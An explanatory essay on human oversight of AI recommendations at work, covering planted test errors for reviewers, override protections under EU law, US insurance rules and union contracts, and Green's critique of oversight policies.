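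In 2001 Denmark changed the law so that aviation staff could report incidents in confidence and without punishment. The country's air traffic service received about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Controllers' error rate can't have risen 65-fold in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from events that would previously have gone unreported. But the same law made it an offence not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to the protection alone.

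A reporting system can still miss most problems. The US health department's inspector general estimated in 2012 that hospital incident reporting systems captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients, often because staff hadn't recognised an event as something to report. Similarly, a worker who doesn't know that the AI's advice was wrong won't report it, even if promised protection.

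An override also differs from a pilot's incident report because it changes what happens next, while the report describes something that has already happened. If an employer protects every override that comes with a reason, workers will make more overrides, both correct and mistaken. That could be expensive for the car-parts managers, whose overrides were mostly wrong. The reply in step 4 therefore has to tell workers frankly when they were mistaken, even though they are protected from punishment.

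Workers can game reason codes by choosing whichever one ends the conversation fastest. If nobody questions "road closed", workers will choose it even when the road is open. A dispatcher could check a random sample against traffic records, and a sudden rise in one code should prompt a phone call before anyone changes the model. Workers also need to believe the promise, which a new manager could withdraw unless a law or union agreement backs it.

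### Planting errors on purpose

As AI systems improve, errors become harder to find and checking becomes less rewarding. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the amount an employer must pay to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rare. A rational employer might then delay adopting the AI or accept its occasional failures.

In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that the problem affects any pay scheme that depends only on whether workers' final answers are right, including bonuses based on random audits. They propose showing workers some deliberately wrong recommendations and paying a bonus for correcting them.

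In the simplest version of their model, suppose the most thorough check possible costs a worker 0.5 in effort, and the employer wants each worker to try hard enough to catch half the errors. The employer can either pay for every right answer or plant errors in 5% of cases and pay 10 for each one the worker corrects.

| Real errors | Average pay per case, paying for right answers | Average bonus per case, with planted errors |
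|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| 1% | 49.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1% | 499.75 | 0.25 |

The bonus stays the same because it depends on how many errors the employer plants, not on how many the AI makes. The comparison leaves out basic wages and the cost of preparing the tests. It also assumes that workers know the rules and respond only to money. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated workers and found that it cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data.

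Airports have used planted tests for years without AI advice. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener that the weapon was a test. Planting errors in AI recommendations would also give an auditor more errors to check. If 1% of a worker's 200 monthly recommendations are wrong, the worker sees only about two real errors a month. Planting errors in 5% of cases adds ten, and the auditor already knows the right answers to those.

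The tests have to look like real mistakes. An employer can alter good recommendations, which is easy but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. It can also reuse mistakes that workers have corrected. These are harder to recognise as tests, but they cover only the kinds of error that somebody has already caught. Yin and colleagues suggest mixing the two methods.

In a yes-or-no task, a worker could also win every bonus by rejecting every recommendation. To prevent this, the employer would have to include test cases in which the advice is right and pay workers for accepting it.

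Planting errors to test workers may lead even honest ones to object too often. Suppose a warning sign is 20 times as common when advice is wrong as when it is right. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, advice with that sign has about a 17% chance of being wrong, and a worker should usually follow it. If the employer plants errors in another 5% of cases, the chance rises to 56%, and the worker will override the advice. But in the cases that aren't tests, about five out of six of those overrides will replace good advice.

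The most serious drawback of planting errors is that someone may act on one. A false threat in an X-ray image disappears when the test ends, but a false drug dose could reach a patient. A hospital would have to stop the order automatically before anyone carried it out, or run the tests on old records. If it also used the results to discipline people, nurses who doubted an alert would have to wonder whether the patient was in danger or their manager was testing them.

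## Laws and labour agreements on the right to override

A law or union contract can bind an employer to its promise not to punish workers for overriding AI recommendations, but many rules on human oversight of AI only require that a person take part in a decision or be able to reject the system's advice. They don't limit what the employer can do to someone who rejects it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight between the companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include many that evaluate workers, help public authorities decide who gets benefits or health care, or form part of a medical device. Software that only plans a delivery route or orders strawberries probably isn't high-risk.

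The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. Those people must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" what it produces, and to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. A supplier could meet much of this with good training materials and an override button, but an employer could still dock a worker's bonus for using the button. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address how a system's design and context cause over-reliance. A compliance score is part of that context, and the supplier may not know about it.

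The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The word "authority" offers the best argument against a compliance score, because a nurse who loses pay for every override has little authority to make one. But the article also leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the supplier's oversight measures, and an employer could argue that this includes setting targets.

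Users must also watch for risks, report them and keep the system's logs for at least six months. Six months would be too short in child welfare, where the outcome that Allegheny County's tool predicts can take two years to appear. But the article also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could demand a longer one.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as evaluating workers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will mostly be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital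 could therefore buy a sepsis alert in early 2028 and keep using it for years without these duties applying. The same regulation weakened a rule already in force, so that employers now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

In a call centre, the Act may also protect the person who oversees agents' scores but not the agents themselves. Software that scores agents' calls is probably high-risk because it evaluates workers, so whoever oversees it must be able to reject a score. But the software that suggests what agents should say probably isn't high-risk, so the Act gives agents no similar right to reject a bad suggestion.

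### The Platform Work Directive

Another EU law, the Platform Work Directive, does protect people who override AI, but it applies only to digital labour platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo. Platforms must appoint enough people to oversee the automated systems that manage their workers. These overseers must have the authority to override automated decisions, and they "shall enjoy protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing their job. "Other adverse treatment" could well include a lost bonus or a low ranking.

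This protects the manager who reverses an automated suspension, but not the courier who ignores a suggested route. Couriers get different rights:

- The platform has to tell them what its systems monitor and which factors matter most in its decisions.
- Only a human can decide to suspend them or close their account.
- They can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply.
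- The platform can't punish them for complaining. If it dismisses a courier who presents evidence of retaliation, it generally has to prove that it had another reason.

A courier who complains about a penalty for avoiding a closed road is therefore better protected than one who only avoids the road. The directive also forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health. This ban might restrict some compliance scores. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings.

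A directive binds governments, and workers generally can't enforce it against a private company until their country has passed its own law. Only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for passing these laws, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before the deadline. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, because *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) tags it alongside the other three. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft.

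Courts and regulators have sometimes acted without the directive. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo's system for ranking riders, which reduced riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were ill or on strike. A compliance score that counts every override, whatever the worker's reason, has the same flaw. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

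### US rules on coverage decisions

US health insurance rules mostly specify who must make a decision and what evidence they must use. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about whether care is necessary on the patient's own medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitable health professional must review a denial before the plan issues it.

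The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said in February 2024 that a Medicare plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. But the plan can't stop paying because of the prediction alone, and has to reassess the patient first. In November 2024 CMS proposed further safeguards on plans' use of AI, but it left them out of the final rule it issued in April 2025.

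California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further for the insurers it covers. It bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on the grounds that the care isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician can make that decision. Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial made on those grounds, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

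These laws give clinicians the power to disagree, and Arizona's requires them to use their own judgment. But none expressly stops an insurer from rating its doctors on how often they agree with the software. A doctor could review every file and still sign the denials because approving too many requests would lead to a bad appraisal.

### Older protections for people who refuse

Some US laws that predate this use of AI may protect health workers better. Texas forbids employers to punish a nurse for refusing to do something that would break the state's nursing rules, if the nurse gives that reason at the time. A nurse in Adam Hart's position, told to give a large volume of fluid to a patient with failing kidneys, would have a reasonable case. Melissa Beebe would have a weaker one, because the blood test she doubted was probably unnecessary but not clearly bad practice. California protects hospital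 staff who complain about the quality of care. This would help a nurse who reported a faulty alert, but may not protect a nurse for overriding one.

California's legislature also passed a broader bill on automated management, SB 7, in 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

### What unions have negotiated

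A union contract can give workers a say before their employer introduces a system. Beebe, who represents the California Nurses Association at UC Davis, used a clause in the union's contract to request a formal discussion about BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest that alerts staff to changes in a patient's vital signs. Scientific American reports that she and her colleagues asked how quickly they had to respond to alerts and whether the device worked on different body types. She said managers had few clear answers. The hospital tried the device for about a year and then dropped it, saying its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

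The clause got the nurses a meeting but didn't let them stop the trial, and nothing in Beebe's account suggests that it protected a nurse who ignored an alert.

Under the Teamsters' national contract, UPS can't dismiss a driver solely on information from GPS or a similar system unless the driver was dishonest. For other offences, it needs a witness or other supporting evidence. This would make it hard to dismiss a driver just for a low score on following ORION's route. It wouldn't stop a manager from calling the driver in to explain the score, the practice the Teamsters' reform group complained about.

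The call-centre agreement that bars managers from searching transcripts for keywords makes it harder for them to build a case against an agent from thousands of calls. But the agent can still lose marks for departing from a prompt.

German employees are in a stronger position because the law requires their elected works council to agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A works council could accept live prompts on condition that managers never see an individual's acceptance rate. The AI Act allows deals like this. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, includes a provision that lets countries and collective agreements protect workers more than the Act does.

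### Would any of these rules forbid NaviHealth's target?

NaviHealth's 1% target is a useful test because it rated case managers without directly deciding anyone's care.

| Rule | Protects someone who disagrees from a penalty? | Would it forbid the target? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not expressly | Perhaps, if a court found that the target removed staff's "authority" |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Yes, if they oversee a platform's systems | No, because NaviHealth isn't a labour platform |
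| Medicare Advantage coverage rules | No | No, but they forbid ending payment on the forecast alone |
| California and Arizona insurance laws | Not expressly | No |
| US rules for most private health plans | Yes, in part | Quite possibly, if NaviHealth's patients had private plans |

The Medicare rules fit this case most closely, since CMS used a length-of-stay forecast as its example. But UnitedHealth says its doctors already decide cases using Medicare's criteria. If an auditor found that a doctor had simply copied the forecast, the insurer would have broken the rules in that case, but it could keep the target. The state laws wouldn't help either, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans.

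A Medicare Advantage rule prohibits plans from paying doctors to withhold necessary care from a particular patient. NaviHealth's target applied to case managers and covered their whole caseload, so it falls outside that rule too.

The rules in the last row of the table are the most promising. Under the Affordable Care Act, federal rules for most job-based and individually bought health plans forbid insurers to base hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely someone is to support denying benefits. The rules don't mention AI, but they apply whether or not it is used. A case manager can miss NaviHealth's target only by keeping patients longer than forecast, so dismissing someone for missing it looks a lot like dismissing them for not supporting enough denials. A court might not agree, because NaviHealth could reply that case managers only make recommendations and that the target was one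 measure among several.

A similar Medicaid rule bars the private companies that run Medicaid plans from paying care reviewers in a way that encourages them to refuse or stop necessary treatment. Extending either rule to Medicare Advantage would do more about a target like NaviHealth's than another requirement that a doctor sign the decision.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Protecting overrides will improve decisions only if people are reasonably good at knowing when to override. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that they usually aren't, and that laws that assume they are can make things worse.

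Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid this restriction by having someone approve the output without really checking it. Another 14 emphasise that staff have discretion. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which generally means that people should be able to disagree with the system, understand it and consider other information.

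He argues that the evidence is against all three approaches. Police in London, who had no obligation to follow a live facial recognition system, thought its matches were right three times as often as they were. US judges regularly depart from risk scores, but doing so typically makes their decisions worse. Explanations often increase people's trust in wrong advice, and over-reliance persists after training.

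Green's second argument is that ineffective oversight can make a bad system look acceptable. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, answer critics by saying that staff check its work, and blame the staff when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds that the people who chose to use such a system bore more of the responsibility.

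Some of the guidance he examined warns that a decision should count as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That could create the opposite problem to a compliance target. Staff who need to show some disagreement could reject a few good recommendations each month, and the agency's records would seem to prove that its oversight was meaningful.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify an algorithm in two stages before using it. The agency would first publish a report showing that the system is reliable and suits the decision. The report would include experimental evidence that people can oversee the system and that it improves their decisions. Developers would test it on members of the public and then on the professionals who would use it. An elected body or the public would then review the report and could reject the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts,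 already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the council's approval.

Under this proposal, some decisions would involve less human oversight. Where an algorithm is trustworthy and a decision needs little discretion, Green would rely mostly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Where the algorithm is unreliable and discretion matters, he would leave the decision entirely to people.

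### Do people oversee badly because employers penalise them?

A possible reply to Green is that people would oversee algorithms better if employers stopped punishing them for overrides. The experiment by Kremer and colleagues supports this, because managers cut the bonuses of people who rightly overrode an algorithm. Green also suggests testing whether requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval improves oversight, but these requirements may discourage staff from objecting, as some in Allegheny County reported.

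Penalties can't explain most of the failures in the research. The London police were free to reject a match. The dermatology physicians who used CORA and the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment could override the AI without penalty, but they still accepted some bad advice. Most of the bail judges made their decisions worse by overriding the algorithm, and more protection wouldn't have improved those overrides.

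Green acknowledges that Allegheny County is the main exception. Staff there caught many of the tool's errors despite the approval rule, and they could check a score against the family's records. So people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well, and access to independent information may matter more than the absence of a penalty.

The evidence is therefore stronger for Green's claim that governments shouldn't assume oversight works than for the reply that penalties are a major reason it fails. Nobody has run the workplace experiment that would settle how much penalties matter. It would score some staff on compliance and not others, using recommendations that researchers know to be right or wrong. But Green's evidence doesn't justify giving up on human oversight, because much of it comes from settings where people had little chance to check the advice.

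The reply does expose a weakness in how Green would test a system. Volunteers in a laboratory don't have a manager who reviews their override rate. A tool could pass the test because the volunteers felt free to correct it, then fail at work because employees didn't feel free to do so. To find out whether its employees could oversee the system, an agency would have to test them under the targets, approval rules and pay they would face on the job.
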